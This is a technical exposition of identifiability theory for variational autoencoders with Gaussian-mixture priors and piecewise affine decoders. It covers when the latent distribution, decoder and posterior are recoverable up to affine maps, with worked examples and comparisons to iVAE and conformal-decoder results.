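Now suppose that an analyst knows the density exactly, but only for negative x. This region holds 27% of the probability, and only 6% of that comes from the larger cluster, whose centre is at 2, on the other side of the boundary. The analyst can still recover both clusters, because the density for x < 0 equals

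N(x; −1, 1) × [ 0.3 + 0.7 exp(3x − 1.5) ]

Far to the left, the exponential term vanishes and only 0.3 N(−1, 1) remains, which gives the weight, mean and variance of the smaller cluster. Subtracting it leaves 0.7 N(2, 1). The recovered formula can also be evaluated at positive x, but it does not match the data density there. At x = 2 it gives 0.281, while the actual density is 0.093.

The same procedure on the positive side gives 0.3 N(−2, 4) + 0.7 N(4, 4), which is the distribution of 2z. Two analysts working on opposite sides would therefore report latent distributions that differ in scale by a factor of 2, though they would agree that the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and that the centres are 3 standard deviations apart. Both would be valid, because the latent z′ = 2z with the decoder f(z′/2) produces the same observations as z with f.

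### The proof

The general proof works the same way. Let (P, f) and (P′, f′) be two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the same data once the noise is removed.

This step of the proof finds a region where both decoders are one-to-one. Near almost every observation, the density of x is a sum of s Gaussian mixtures, one for each of the s latent values that f sends to that observation. Each mixture is the prior transformed by an affine map, so its total mass is 1, and extending the formula for this local density to the whole space and integrating it gives s. The calculation uses only the density of x near the point, so both models must give the same s. Weak injectivity provides a ball where s = 1 for f, so f′ is also one-to-one at almost every point there.

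**Each decoder can be replaced by one affine map.** We can shrink the ball until both decoders are affine on the latent values they map into it. Let a and a′ be the affine maps that agree with f and f′ on those values, extended to the whole latent space. If n > m, the outputs in the ball form a patch of a flat m-dimensional surface, which is the range of both a and a′. Affine maps send Gaussians to Gaussians, so a(z) and a′(z′) both follow Gaussian mixtures. Inside the ball, both densities equal the density of the data.

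Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, meaning that each equals its own Taylor series near every point. Two analytic functions on the same connected space that agree on a small ball agree everywhere. The densities of a(z) and a′(z′) agree on a small ball, so they agree on the whole surface, and a(z) and a′(z′) have the same distribution.

Two finite Gaussian mixtures with the same density have the same components and weights. In one dimension, subtracting one mixture from the other gives a weighted sum of different Gaussian densities that is zero everywhere. Far to the right, the density with the largest variance, or the largest mean if variances tie, exceeds all the others by a factor that grows without limit, so its coefficient must be zero. Removing it and repeating the argument shows that every coefficient is zero. In several dimensions, the same argument works after projecting the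 components onto a line along which they all remain different.

Since a(z) and a′(z′) have the same distribution, h = a′⁻¹ ∘ a maps P to P′, and h is affine and invertible because a and a′ are.

The first assumption's restriction to finite mixtures matters for the matching step. Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that finite mixtures determine their components exactly when the densities in the family are linearly independent. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) extend this result to time series that switch between regimes. Infinite mixtures may not determine their components. For example, a continuous mixture of N(μ, 1), with μ following N(0, 1), is N(0, 2), which is also a single Gaussian. According to *Identifiability of infinite location-scale Gaussian mixtures* (2026), seemingly minor changes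 to the set of allowed means and scales can change whether such mixtures are identifiable.

The same proof works for mixtures of other exponential families if the mixture density is analytic and affine maps keep the distribution within the family.

The proof uses only one small region of the data, so it does not show how the decoder's other affine pieces fit together. Recovering the decoder therefore requires more assumptions.

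### Models that break the theorem

Kivva and colleagues use the absolute-value decoder x = |z| to show that weak injectivity cannot simply be dropped. Suppose two priors each have three equally likely clusters, all with the same variance, centred at −2, −1 and 3 in the first prior and at −2, 1 and 3 in the second. The clusters at −1 and 1 produce the same distribution of |z|, so both priors give the same data distribution. But no affine map takes one prior to the other, because the gaps between neighbouring centres are 1 and 4 in the first and 3 and 2 in the second.

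Near any positive x, the density contains six Gaussians, centred at ±1, ±2 and ±3. The integral in the first step of the proof equals 2. The data determine the six Gaussians but not which Gaussian in each mirrored pair belongs to the prior. This leaves eight possible choices, or four if mirror images count as the same, and no affine map turns any of the four into another.

Even the number of clusters can be ambiguous. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) notes that an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) gives the same distribution of |z| as N(2, 1) alone. Giving the clusters different variances does not restore identifiability, since equal mixtures of N(1, 1) and N(3, 4) and of N(−1, 1) and N(3, 4) also give the same distribution of |z|.

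Some decoders that fold the whole latent space can still be handled, however. Wu replaces weak injectivity with a condition on the boundaries between regions of the observation space. Take the continuous decoder

- 2 − z for z ≤ 0
- 2 − 2z for z between 0 and 1
- 4z − 4 for z between 1 and 2
- z + 2 for z > 2

Nearly every positive x comes from two latent values. Just below x = 2 they lie on the second and third pieces, and just above it on the first and third. When the density formulas from the two sides are extended to the whole line and compared, the Gaussians that come through the third piece appear in both and cancel. The Gaussians that appear only in the formula from below x = 2 are the whole latent mixture transformed by the second piece, which gives the prior up to an affine map. This comparison fails for |z| because both pieces begin to contribute at x = 0, and nothing separates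 their contributions.

Wu's theorem requires at least one boundary where a single piece starts or stops contributing. It also requires that, in both models, no two combinations of a piece and a component give the same Gaussian. The second condition fails only for exceptional parameter values. Neither the boundary condition nor weak injectivity implies the other. The newer theorem covers only the case m = n with invertible pieces, whereas most VAEs have far fewer latents than observed variables.

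The restriction on the decoder is also necessary. If f can be any function, any Gaussian mixture can serve as the prior. For the one-dimensional example, give z′ a standard normal prior and use the decoder

g(z′) = f( F⁻¹(Φ(z′)) )

where F is the distribution function of the original two-cluster prior. This model sends z′ = 0, the median of its prior, to x = 2.89, the median of the data, and it reproduces every other percentile in the same way. It has one cluster instead of two, and the shape of the second cluster is now part of the decoder. Because g is curved, it lies outside the family, but a large ReLU network can come close to it, so the theorem excludes only exact ties.

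The prior cannot be arbitrary either. In the same example, let the latent be x itself, with the data distribution as its prior and the identity as the decoder. This model fits perfectly, and its decoder is affine and injective. The density of its prior jumps at zero, but every affine image of the original mixture has a smooth density, so no affine map takes the original mixture to this prior.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

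Locatello and colleagues proved that, for every prior with independent coordinates, there are alternative latent representations that are completely entangled with the original and fit the data equally well. This result covers some Gaussian mixtures. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with the distribution 0.3 N(−1, 1) + 0.7 N(2, 1). Their joint distribution is a mixture of four Gaussians centered at the corners of a square, with weights 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49. By the theorem, some map h preserves this prior and mixes the two latents.

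Because h is curved, the alternative model's decoder f ∘ h⁻¹ is not piecewise affine. Locatello and colleagues placed no restriction on the decoder, so the two theorems concern different families of models.

With a single Gaussian, h is just a rotation, so the entangled rival stays in the family. The affine theorem still holds but is almost trivial, because any two Gaussians with invertible covariances differ by an affine map whatever the data look like. Kivva and colleagues correctly describe the ordinary VAE as a special case of their results, but in that case their theorem gives no information about the latent distribution and no way to distinguish a single latent from a combination of several.

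The data also leave the rotation of the latent space undetermined when the prior has four clusters. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the square of clusters into a diamond, and the result is again a Gaussian mixture with a piecewise affine decoder. Unlike rotating a standard normal, this changes the prior, so a user who knew from other evidence where the clusters should lie could undo the rotation.

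Assuming independent latents would also make them identifiable here. The theorem leaves only an affine ambiguity, so the remaining problem is linear ICA, which is solvable because these latents are not Gaussian.

### From an affine map to separate latents

Independence is a strong assumption for latents such as severity and age. Kivva and colleagues obtain separate latents from the weaker assumption that the latents are independent within each cluster, so that every cluster's covariance matrix is diagonal. They also require two clusters for which the ratio of a latent's variance in one cluster to its variance in the other is different for each latent. The prior is then identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift.

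The proof is short. Let A be the linear part of the affine map between two models that both have diagonal covariances. A cluster with covariance Σ in the first model has covariance AΣAᵀ in the second. For the two special clusters this implies

Σ₁′ Σ₂′⁻¹ A = A Σ₁ Σ₂⁻¹

The matrix Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ is diagonal and contains the variance ratios, so each column of A is an eigenvector of Σ₁′Σ₂′⁻¹. That matrix is diagonal too, and its entries are the same ratios in some order. Since all the ratios differ, its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes. Each column of A therefore has a single non-zero entry, which means that A only reorders and rescales the latents. The scale factors can be negative. (An appendix to the 2022 paper describes them as positive, but reversing a latent leaves every assumption intact.)

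Suppose one group of patients has covariance diag(1, 1) and another has diag(4, 1), so severity varies more in the second group and age varies equally in both. After a 45-degree rotation, the second covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, which violates the assumption that covariances are diagonal. An analyst who fitted the rotated version without this restriction could still find the true axes as the eigenvectors of this matrix. If the second group had covariance diag(4, 4), the rotation would change neither matrix and the ambiguity would remain. With diag(4, 3.9), the rotated matrix has 3.95 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it, so the axes are identifiable in principle but there is little evidence for them.

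Two clusters are enough for any number of latents if all the ratios differ. The latents may also be correlated across the whole population. In one of Wu's examples, two equally likely clusters centered at (0, 0) and (3, 3) have independent latents within each cluster but an overall covariance of 2.25.

With two clusters, though, the data cannot show that the assumption of diagonal covariances is false, because for any two covariance matrices there is a linear map that makes both diagonal. If severity and age are correlated within both groups, a model with diagonal covariances can still fit perfectly, because its decoder can undo the map. When the ratios differ, the theorem guarantees that this solution is unique up to order, scale and shift, but its latents are linear combinations of severity and age. With three or more clusters, a single map usually cannot make all the covariances diagonal,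 so a false assumption can show up as a poor fit.

The cluster label may itself consist of several hidden discrete variables. For example, one yes-or-no variable might shift only the first latent and another only the second, which gives four clusters. A single label with four values would describe the same prior. Kivva and colleagues prove that the number of discrete variables, the number of values each can take and their joint distribution are identifiable up to relabelling under three further conditions:

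- For any group of latents, different settings of the discrete variables that influence it must give it different distributions.
- The description must use as many discrete variables as possible, since one can always merge two into one.
- The set of latents that one discrete variable influences must not contain the set that another influences.

The example meets the last condition. It would fail if the second variable shifted both latents.

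### What affine recovery tells a user

Without the conditions on the variances, a user cannot interpret any single coordinate, but many facts about the clusters are identifiable because they are the same in every equivalent model. These include the number of clusters, the share of the population in each, the overlap between clusters and the ratio of their volumes. The distance between two centres is also identifiable when measured in standard deviations of one of the clusters along the line that joins them. If one centre lies a third of the way between two others, it does so in every equivalent model.

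A researcher could therefore report that patients form two groups of 30% and 70%, with centres three standard deviations apart. Claiming that the groups differ in severity but not age would require the stronger result. Within-group correlations between latents are not identifiable either, because an affine map can turn any covariance matrix into any other.

Even the claim that there are two groups depends on the assumptions about the real process. If the data in the one-dimensional example came from a single Gaussian latent through the curved decoder g, the fitted model would still have clusters of 30% and 70%, but they would not correspond to anything in the true latent variable.

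Linear prediction does not need the individual latent coordinates, because the coefficients can adjust to any invertible affine transformation of the latents. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) use this in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*. Their data come from several environments, such as different experimental conditions, and each environment shifts the latents and the outcome by a different random amount. They learn the latents with an autoencoder, then fit a linear predictor that limits the worst-case error over a range of new shifts. They prove that this error has an explicit formula for any invertible affine transformation of the true latents. Their training also pushes the latents in each environment towards a Gaussian, so the environments act as mixture components with observed labels.

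Their predictor needs the latent values for each observation, up to a single affine map shared by the whole data set. The theorem for weakly injective decoders gives only the distribution of those values over the population. Linking them to individual observations also requires recovering the decoder, which Kivva and colleagues do for decoders that are continuous and injective everywhere.

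## From the latent distribution to the decoder and the posterior

Two models can have the same latent distribution across the population and still give different posteriors for a single observation, because the posterior also depends on the decoder.

### One latent distribution, two posteriors

Let z be a severity score with the prior ½ N(−2, 1) + ½ N(2, 1), and let the decoder be x = z with negligible noise. Wu gives another model with the same prior, but its decoder reverses the sign of z between −1 and 1 and leaves other values unchanged. Because the prior is symmetric about zero, both models produce the same distribution of data.

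Both models infer z = 3 for a patient with x = 3, but for a patient with x = 0.5, the original model infers 0.5 and the rival infers −0.5. About 16% of the population falls in the mirrored interval. Two similar patients, with x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, are 0.2 apart in the original latent space and 2 apart in the rival's. A little noise spreads the posteriors out but leaves them mirrored, and it splits some of them. For x = 1, the original posterior has one narrow peak around 1, while the rival's has one peak just above 1 and another just above −1.

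This is consistent with the theorem about the latent distribution, which guarantees only that an affine map relates the two priors. Here the priors are identical, but no affine map relates the posteriors. The only affine maps that preserve this prior are keeping z as it is and replacing z by −z. The first works for the outer patients and the second for those in the middle, but neither works for everyone.

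### Continuous and injective decoders

Kivva and colleagues therefore define two kinds of identifiability. The prior alone is identifiable up to an affine transformation if some affine map h carries P to P′. The prior and decoder together are identifiable if the same h also satisfies f′ = f ∘ h⁻¹. Their Theorem 3.2(c) establishes the second kind when the piecewise affine decoder is continuous and injective everywhere, not just near some observations. ReLU networks are always continuous, so injectivity is the harder condition to meet in practice. The theorem recovers the decoder as a function, but Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that the function need not determine the network's weights. For example, reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

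The theorem about the latent distribution gives an affine map h₀ that carries P to P′. Let T = h₀⁻¹ ∘ f′⁻¹ ∘ f. This map decodes a latent value with f, returns it to latent space with f′⁻¹, and then applies h₀⁻¹. T is continuous and piecewise affine, and it carries P to itself. The rest of the proof shows that T is a single affine map.

Suppose that T equals T₁ on one side of a flat boundary and a different affine map T₂ on the other. Each of these maps, extended to the whole latent space, carries the whole mixture to itself, by the same analytic argument as before. The combination M = T₂⁻¹ ∘ T₁ therefore also preserves the mixture. Because T is continuous, T₁ and T₂ agree on the boundary, so M leaves every point of the boundary in place. A map that does this without being the identity has to stretch, shear or reflect the space:

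- Stretching or compressing would change the volumes of the clusters, but M only permutes the clusters, so the product of their volumes must stay the same.
- Repeating a shear distorts a cluster without limit. But a map that permutes finitely many clusters brings each of them back to itself after some number of repetitions.
- A reflection would mean that T folds the space along the boundary and sends both sides to the same place, which is impossible because T is injective.

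M must therefore be the identity, so T is affine. With h = h₀ ∘ T, the same affine map now carries P to P′ and f to f′. (The published proof passes over the shear, but Wu notes that no shear can preserve such a mixture.)

The sign flip is injective, but the argument fails at −1 and 1, where the flip jumps because the pieces z and −z do not agree. A ReLU network could approximate the flip by joining the pieces with very steep segments, but its output would then rise, fall and rise again, and a continuous function of one variable that does this is not injective.

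Continuity is not enough without injectivity. Kivva and colleagues construct two continuous decoders that turn the same symmetric prior into the same data:

| Latent value | Decoder f | Decoder g |
|---|---|---|
| below −4 | (z + 4)/5 | (z + 4)/5 |
| −4 to −2 | z + 4 | −z − 4 |
| −2 to 2 | −z | z |
| 2 to 4 | z − 4 | 4 − z |
| above 4 | z − 4 | z − 4 |

The observation x = 1 could come from −1, −3 or 5 under f, and from 1, 3 or 5 under g. The value 5 has only a 1% probability in either model, so the posterior mean is −1.93 under f and 2.02 under g. Both decoders are weakly injective, because any x above 2 comes from a single latent value. The data therefore determine the latent distribution here, but not the decoder.

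Many ReLU decoders lie between these cases. Some continuous decoders, such as max(0, z), are one-to-one for almost every observation. Kivva and colleagues show that such a decoder is identifiable up to an affine map on each connected region of the latent space where it is one-to-one. The map may differ between regions, so the scale for one group of patients may not apply to another.

The decoder theorem also applies to the ordinary VAE, for which the theorem about the latent distribution adds almost nothing. An affine map that preserves the standard normal is a rotation or a reflection, so a continuous, injective, piecewise affine decoder is identifiable up to one of these. Kivva and colleagues note that this case also follows from earlier work on ReLU networks. The result excludes alternatives that a more flexible decoder would allow. For example, turning each latent point by an angle that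 depends on its distance from the origin preserves the normal prior but requires a curved decoder. The ambiguity of the linear example remains, so a user still cannot interpret any single coordinate.

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues use the same two steps to identify latent time series that switch between regimes, assuming a weakly injective prior and a continuous, injective decoder. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) sketches a similar extension for patients with repeated visits. A patient's latent states over all visits jointly follow a Gaussian mixture, and one decoder serves every visit and every patient, so a single affine map should relate two equivalent models across all visits and patients. The paper leaves the full proof for future work, and its fitted model does not meet the conditions. The decoder uses curved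 ELU activations, its architecture doesn't guarantee injectivity, and the model learns the noise variance, which the theorem assumes is known.

### What follows for the posterior

Once the same map h(z) = Az + b relates both the priors and the decoders, it also carries the original posterior to the rival's, as in the impossibility argument. For an affine map, the densities satisfy

p′(z′|x) = p(h⁻¹(z′)|x) / |det A|

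If the original model is the true process, every model in the family that fits perfectly has the true posterior in different affine coordinates.

The matrix A and the shift b are the same for every x, so in one dimension, two patients whose severity is known precisely from another source would fix the scale for the whole population. If only the latent distribution were identifiable, this calibration could fail. In the sign-flip example, two patients from the outer regions would set a scale that is wrong for everyone in the middle.

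The formula applies to the model posterior, which the encoder only approximates. It also assumes that the data determine the latent coordinates up to an affine map, whereas some applied work takes these coordinates as given. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a posterior over a hidden disease state from several patient cohorts, given common latent coordinates, and treats recovering such coordinates from raw data as a separate requirement.

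### Decoders that jump or fold

Wu drops both continuity and injectivity. His conditions concern how the clusters of the prior interact with the affine pieces of the decoder.

- **No coincidences.** As in his theorem about the latent distribution, no two combinations of a piece and a cluster may give the same Gaussian.
- **Solo boundaries.** That theorem also needs one boundary where a single piece starts or stops contributing to the density of x. Recovering the decoder requires such a boundary for every piece.
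- **No affine symmetry.** Only the identity may carry the mixture to itself. The prior of the sign-flip example violates this condition, because replacing z by −z swaps its two clusters.

With these conditions, Wu obtains four levels of identifiability, each up to one affine map:

| What the data determine | Conditions |
|---|---|
| the latent distribution | no coincidences; at least one solo boundary |
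| the decoder | also a solo boundary for every piece, and no affine symmetry |
| the posterior for almost every observation | nothing further |
| the latent value behind each observation | also an injective decoder |

The last level is the traditional goal of independent component analysis, and it assumes no observation noise. With noise, even a perfectly known injective decoder leaves a range of possible latent values, so a user can recover at most the posterior.

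If both models meet Kivva and colleagues' condition on diagonal covariances and variance ratios, the affine map at every level reduces to reordering, scaling and shifting. Wu's theorems do not require independence between latents for any other result.

The no-coincidence condition has to hold for both the true and the fitted model. Wu proves that if the other conditions hold for one model, they also hold for the other, so a user can check the boundaries and symmetries of the fitted model. But the user still has to assume that the true process has Gaussian clusters and a piecewise affine decoder without coincidences.

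Affine symmetry is rare in mixtures of two or more clusters. A symmetry can only exchange clusters that have the same weight and the same volume, so if all the weights differ, or all the volumes do, it must map each cluster to itself. Such a map is the identity if the centres do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension than the latent space, such as a line or plane. Two clusters almost always rule out symmetries other than the identity too, but the exceptions can look natural. Suppose the latents are severity and age, and two groups of patients have covariances diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 1). If the groups differ in average severity but not in average age, mirroring age about its common mean preserves both clusters. A rival model could then reverse age only among patients of moderate severity.

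### Matching Gaussians region by region

The folding decoder from the previous section shows how the proof works. Its pieces are 2 − z for z below 0, 2 − 2z between 0 and 1, 4z − 4 between 1 and 2, and z + 2 above 2. Let the prior be 0.3 N(−1, 1) + 0.7 N(2, 1). The density of x then has a different formula in each of three regions:

| Observations | Contributing pieces | Gaussians in the density |
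|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 − 2z | 0.3 N(4, 4) and 0.7 N(−2, 4) |
| | 4z − 4 | 0.3 N(−8, 16) and 0.7 N(4, 16) |
| 2 to 4 | 2 − z | 0.3 N(3, 1) and 0.7 N(0, 1) |
| | 4z − 4 | 0.3 N(−8, 16) and 0.7 N(4, 16) |
| above 4 | 2 − z | 0.3 N(3, 1) and 0.7 N(0, 1) |
| | z + 2 | 0.3 N(1, 1) and 0.7 N(4, 1) |

An analyst with unlimited data can recover the four Gaussians in each region and their weights, because the values of a finite Gaussian mixture on any interval determine the whole mixture. To find which Gaussians belong to the same piece, the analyst has to look at the boundaries between regions. At x = 2, N(4, 4) and N(−2, 4) disappear, and N(3, 1) and N(0, 1) appear. The weights of the two that disappear add up to 1, so exactly one piece has stopped contributing, and these two Gaussians are the whole prior mapped through that piece. At x = 4, N(−8, 16) and N(4, 16) are replaced by N(1, 1) and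 N(4, 1).

Any of these four pairs can serve as the latent distribution. Suppose the analyst chooses 0.3 N(1, 1) + 0.7 N(4, 1) and calls its variable z′. The weights then determine the remaining pieces of the decoder. For the pair N(3, 1) and N(0, 1), the piece must move the mean of the cluster with weight 0.3 from 1 to 3 and the mean of the cluster with weight 0.7 from 4 to 0, so it is x = 4 − z′. Since it produces the observations above 2, it applies for z′ below 2. The other pieces are 6 − 2z′ between 2 and 3, 4z′ − 12 between 3 and 4, and z′ itself above 4. Together the pieces cover the line without gaps or overlaps and form the original decoder with z′ = z + 2.

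Wu's general proof takes the same route. Two models that produce the same data distribution have the same Gaussians in every region. The no-coincidence condition means each Gaussian comes from only one combination of piece and cluster in each model, so the matches in different regions cannot conflict. Both models therefore have the same number of clusters, the same number of pieces and the same boundaries. Where only one piece of the true decoder starts or stops, only one piece of the fitted decoder does too, and the two sets of Gaussians give an affine map between the latent distributions. If every piece has such a boundary, every piece gives an affine map in this way. Any two of these maps could differ only by a symmetry of the mixture. The mixture has no symmetries, so the maps are all equal.

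In this example, the posterior puts all its probability on two values of z, and the data determine both. The observation x = 3 comes from z = −1 or from z = 1.75. The prior density is 0.123 at −1 and 0.273 at 1.75, but the decoder piece at 1.75 is steeper and spreads its probability over four times the length in x, so the posterior probabilities are 64% and 36%. The analyst who uses z′ = z + 2 would find 1 and 3.75 with the same probabilities. The encoder of a standard VAE would approximate this posterior poorly because a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate values.

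### Why the conditions matter

If the two clusters had equal weights, the mixture would be symmetric about 0.5. The weights would no longer distinguish the clusters, and 2z could replace the piece 2 − 2z between 0 and 1. The new piece covers the same observations with the same density, so the distribution of the data would not change. But the observation x = 1.6 would come from z = 0.8 or 1.4 instead of z = 0.2 or 1.4. Neither decoder has coincidences and every piece has a solo boundary, so the symmetry alone causes the failure.

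Wu argues that a similar rival exists for any symmetric mixture. He proves that if a Gaussian mixture has an affine symmetry other than the identity, it has such a symmetry that returns every point to its starting place after finitely many repetitions. Any bounded region with flat faces can be enlarged by adding its finitely many images under this symmetry, and the symmetry maps the enlarged region onto itself. Applying the symmetry only inside the enlarged region preserves the prior, so combining this change with the decoder gives a rival that fits equally well. In the sign-flip example, the region is the interval from −1 to 1.

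The absolute-value decoder shows that the boundary condition cannot be dropped either. The two mixtures with unequal variances that gave the same distribution of |z| in the previous section have no affine symmetry and no coincidences, so identifiability fails only because the solo boundary is missing. Wu shows that the same construction works in any number of dimensions, with a decoder that folds the space along a plane.

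Wu calls these two conditions necessary, but they are necessary only for the model class as a whole. Some models that violate them are still identifiable. A single Gaussian has many symmetries, but Kivva and colleagues' theorem still recovers a continuous, injective decoder up to a rotation or reflection. Wu's rival decoders are discontinuous at the edges of the region they alter, so the theorem excludes them. Wu describes his assumptions as a trade rather than a strict improvement. He has not established whether the no-coincidence condition is necessary.

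### Which decoders the theorem covers

All four of Wu's levels require equal numbers of latent and observed variables. Most VAEs don't meet this condition, so Kivva and colleagues' decoder theorem is the relevant one, even though it requires injectivity.

Like the other two conditions, the boundary conditions fail only for exceptional parameter values if each affine piece has its own independent parameters. A ReLU network is continuous, however, which forces neighbouring pieces to meet, and pieces that meet can start or stop contributing together. For example, take the continuous decoder

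- z for z ≤ 0
- −z for z between 0 and 1
- z − 2 for z > 1

As x rises past −1, the second and third pieces start contributing together. At x = 0, the first two stop together, so no piece starts or stops alone. Changing the slopes slightly, while keeping their signs and the continuity, does not remove the problem, so such failures are not confined to exceptional parameter values. In one dimension, Wu estimates that they become exponentially less likely as the number of pieces grows. He conjectures that they also become rarer in higher dimensions, but the conjecture does not cover networks that reuse the same weights in several places.

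This decoder is weakly injective, since any x below −1 comes from only one latent value, so the data still determine the latent distribution up to an affine map. Wu also has a version of the decoder theorem that drops the boundary conditions but requires the two models to share a latent distribution, the cluster weights to be distinct, and the pieces and clusters to satisfy a somewhat stronger no-coincidence condition. With the prior 0.3 N(−1, 1) + 0.7 N(2, 1), the example meets these requirements. Together, the two papers therefore identify its decoder, and so the posterior, among weakly injective alternatives without such coincidences, although neither paper's main decoder theorem applies.

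## Other assumptions that restore identifiability

The mixture theorems use only the distribution of x, but they require a piecewise affine decoder. If the modeller also observes a suitable extra variable, the decoder can be almost any injective function, as Khemakhem and colleagues proved for a model they call the identifiable VAE (iVAE). Other researchers have used only x and replaced the piecewise affine requirement with a different restriction.

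### Using an observed label

Let u be the extra variable, for example the hospital ward that treated a patient, or the time of a measurement. In an iVAE, u changes the distribution of the latents and affects x only through them. Given u, the latents are independent, and each has a density of the form

p(zᵢ|u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp( Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) λᵢₖ(u) ) / Zᵢ(u)

The sufficient statistics T are the same for every u, and only the coefficients λ change. Z makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian latent with mean μ(u) and variance σ²(u) has two statistics, z and z², with coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The noise must have a known distribution so that the analyst can remove it, as in the mixture proof.

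Suppose two models give the same distribution of x for every u. Take one observation x, and let z and z′ be the latent values from which the two decoders produce it. In the first model, the density of x is the density of z divided by V(x), the factor by which the decoder expands volume at that point:

log p(x|u) = log p(z|u) − log V(x)

The rival satisfies the same equation with z′ and its own factor V′(x). Both factors come from the unknown Jacobians of the decoders, but neither depends on u. Subtracting the equation for one value u₀ from the equation for another value u therefore removes them:

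log p(z|u) − log p(z|u₀) = log p′(z′|u) − log p′(z′|u₀)

The functions Q cancel for the same reason. The left side is now a weighted sum of the statistics T(z), with weights λ(u) − λ(u₀), plus a constant. The right side has the same form in T′(z′).

With one latent, an analyst can recover its value directly from the data. Suppose severity follows N(0, 1) on ward A and N(1, 1) on ward B. At severity z, the log-density on ward B minus the log-density on ward A is z − 0.5. If a record is 2.7 times as common on ward B as on ward A, its log-ratio is about 1, so the patient's severity is about 1.5, whatever the decoder.

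With m latents and k statistics for each, there are mk statistics to solve for, and each value of u other than u₀ gives one equation. The theorem therefore asks for mk + 1 values of u whose differences λ(u) − λ(u₀) form an invertible matrix. Solving the equations gives

T(z) = A T′(z′) + c

where A and c are the same for every x. Ten Gaussian latents whose means and variances both vary need 21 values of u. The values must also differ in the right ways. If age has the same distribution on every ward, its coefficient differences are all zero, and adding more wards doesn't help.

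### From statistics to separate latents

The matrix A could still mix the latents, but not if they are Gaussian with both statistics. In that case, the linear relation expresses both zᵢ and zᵢ² as sums of terms in z′ⱼ and z′ⱼ², without products of different latents. The expression for zᵢ cannot contain a square, because zᵢ² would then contain a fourth power. It also cannot contain two different latents, such as z′₁ and z′₂, because zᵢ² would then contain their product. So zᵢ equals a z′ⱼ + c for a single j, and the two models differ only in the order, scale and shift of the latents.

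The calculation fails if u changes only the means. For example, suppose severity and age have unit variance on three wards, with means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives means (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the rotated latents are still independent with unit variance on every ward. The rotated model belongs to the same family and fits equally well, so a user can't interpret the individual coordinates. Adding a fourth ward with covariance diag(4, 1) would rule out this rotation, as unequal changes in variance did for Gaussian mixtures.

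Two assumptions need particular attention in practice. The first is that the latents are independent within each ward, so severity and age may be correlated across the whole hospital but not among patients on the same ward. The second is that u has no direct effect on x. If ward B uses a different laboratory, the decoder differs between wards, and the volume factors no longer cancel.

### A mixture component as a hidden label

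If nobody recorded the wards, the data follow the weighted sum of the ward distributions. The subtraction argument would still apply if an analyst could split that sum into its parts. An arbitrary decoder allows many splits, but a piecewise affine decoder allows only one way to separate the Gaussian components in each region, as in the mixture proof.

Wu therefore treats each mixture component as a domain whose label is missing. For m Gaussian latents, the iVAE needs more than 2m labelled domains, while Wu's theorems generally need only two unlabelled components. Fewer are enough because the decoder restriction already rules out every alternative except affine maps of the latents, whereas the iVAE's labels must also rule out nonlinear maps. Labels can also be combined with a decoder restriction. Wu mentions a theorem by Yang and colleagues in which two observed classes are enough if the decoder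 preserves volume.

### Decoders that preserve angles

Without labels, requiring the decoder to preserve volume does not restore identifiability. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that for any volume-preserving decoder, other volume-preserving decoders fit the data equally well, even if the analyst knows the prior. They compare such decoders to an incompressible fluid, which can be stirred without limit, while a rigid solid can only move and turn. With m latents, volume preservation imposes one equation on the decoder's partial derivatives at each point, whereas angle preservation imposes m(m + 1)/2 − 1, or 54 when m = 10.

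A conformal decoder preserves angles. Near any point, it only rotates the latent space and scales it equally in all directions, though the rotation and scale can change from point to point. If f and f′ are both conformal and produce the same observations, then the map f′⁻¹ ∘ f from one latent space to the other is conformal too, even if there are many more observed variables than latents. Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that in three or more dimensions, the only such maps are those built from shifts, rotations, uniform scalings and inversions, which send a point at distance r from some centre to distance 1/r.

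Assumptions about the prior remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Buchholz and colleagues assume independent latents, at most one of them Gaussian, and prove that the latents are identifiable up to order, signs, shift and one shared scale factor. In two dimensions there are far more conformal maps, and their proof for that case requires latents that fill bounded intervals, with densities bounded above and away from zero.

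The linear example with W = diag(2, 1) is not conformal because one latent has twice the effect of the other. To allow for such differences, Buchholz and colleagues let a separate function distort each latent before the conformal map. The latents are then identifiable up to these distortions, as long as no conformal model with two or more Gaussian latents fits the same data.

Gresele and colleagues' criterion is weaker, because it allows the perpendicular columns of the Jacobian to have any lengths. For some decoders that meet it, another decoder also meets it and produces the same data distribution from different latents. For example, a cloud of points with the same density in every direction from its centre can be described by three latents, distance from the centre, latitude and longitude. These act in perpendicular directions whichever line through the centre is the polar axis, but moving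 the axis gives a new latitude that depends on both the old latitude and the old longitude.

For decoders whose Jacobian columns are perpendicular, Buchholz and colleagues prove only a local result in the general case. Smoothly deforming such a decoder must change the data distribution if the columns stay perpendicular and the decoder's values near the edge of the latent region stay fixed. Isolated decoders that produce the same distribution remain possible, but Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical decoders of this kind are identifiable. Since the ELBO tends to make the columns perpendicular, a proof would explain much of what ordinary VAEs achieve on benchmarks.

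### Decoders that preserve distances

A stronger condition, that the decoder is a local isometry, leaves a simpler problem. It means that every small step in latent space changes the observation by a step of the same length, so JᵀJ is the identity at every point, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The map between the latent spaces of two such models also preserves distances, so it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. If the latents are independent and not Gaussian, linear ICA finds the right rotation. Forré's notes include proofs of this step.

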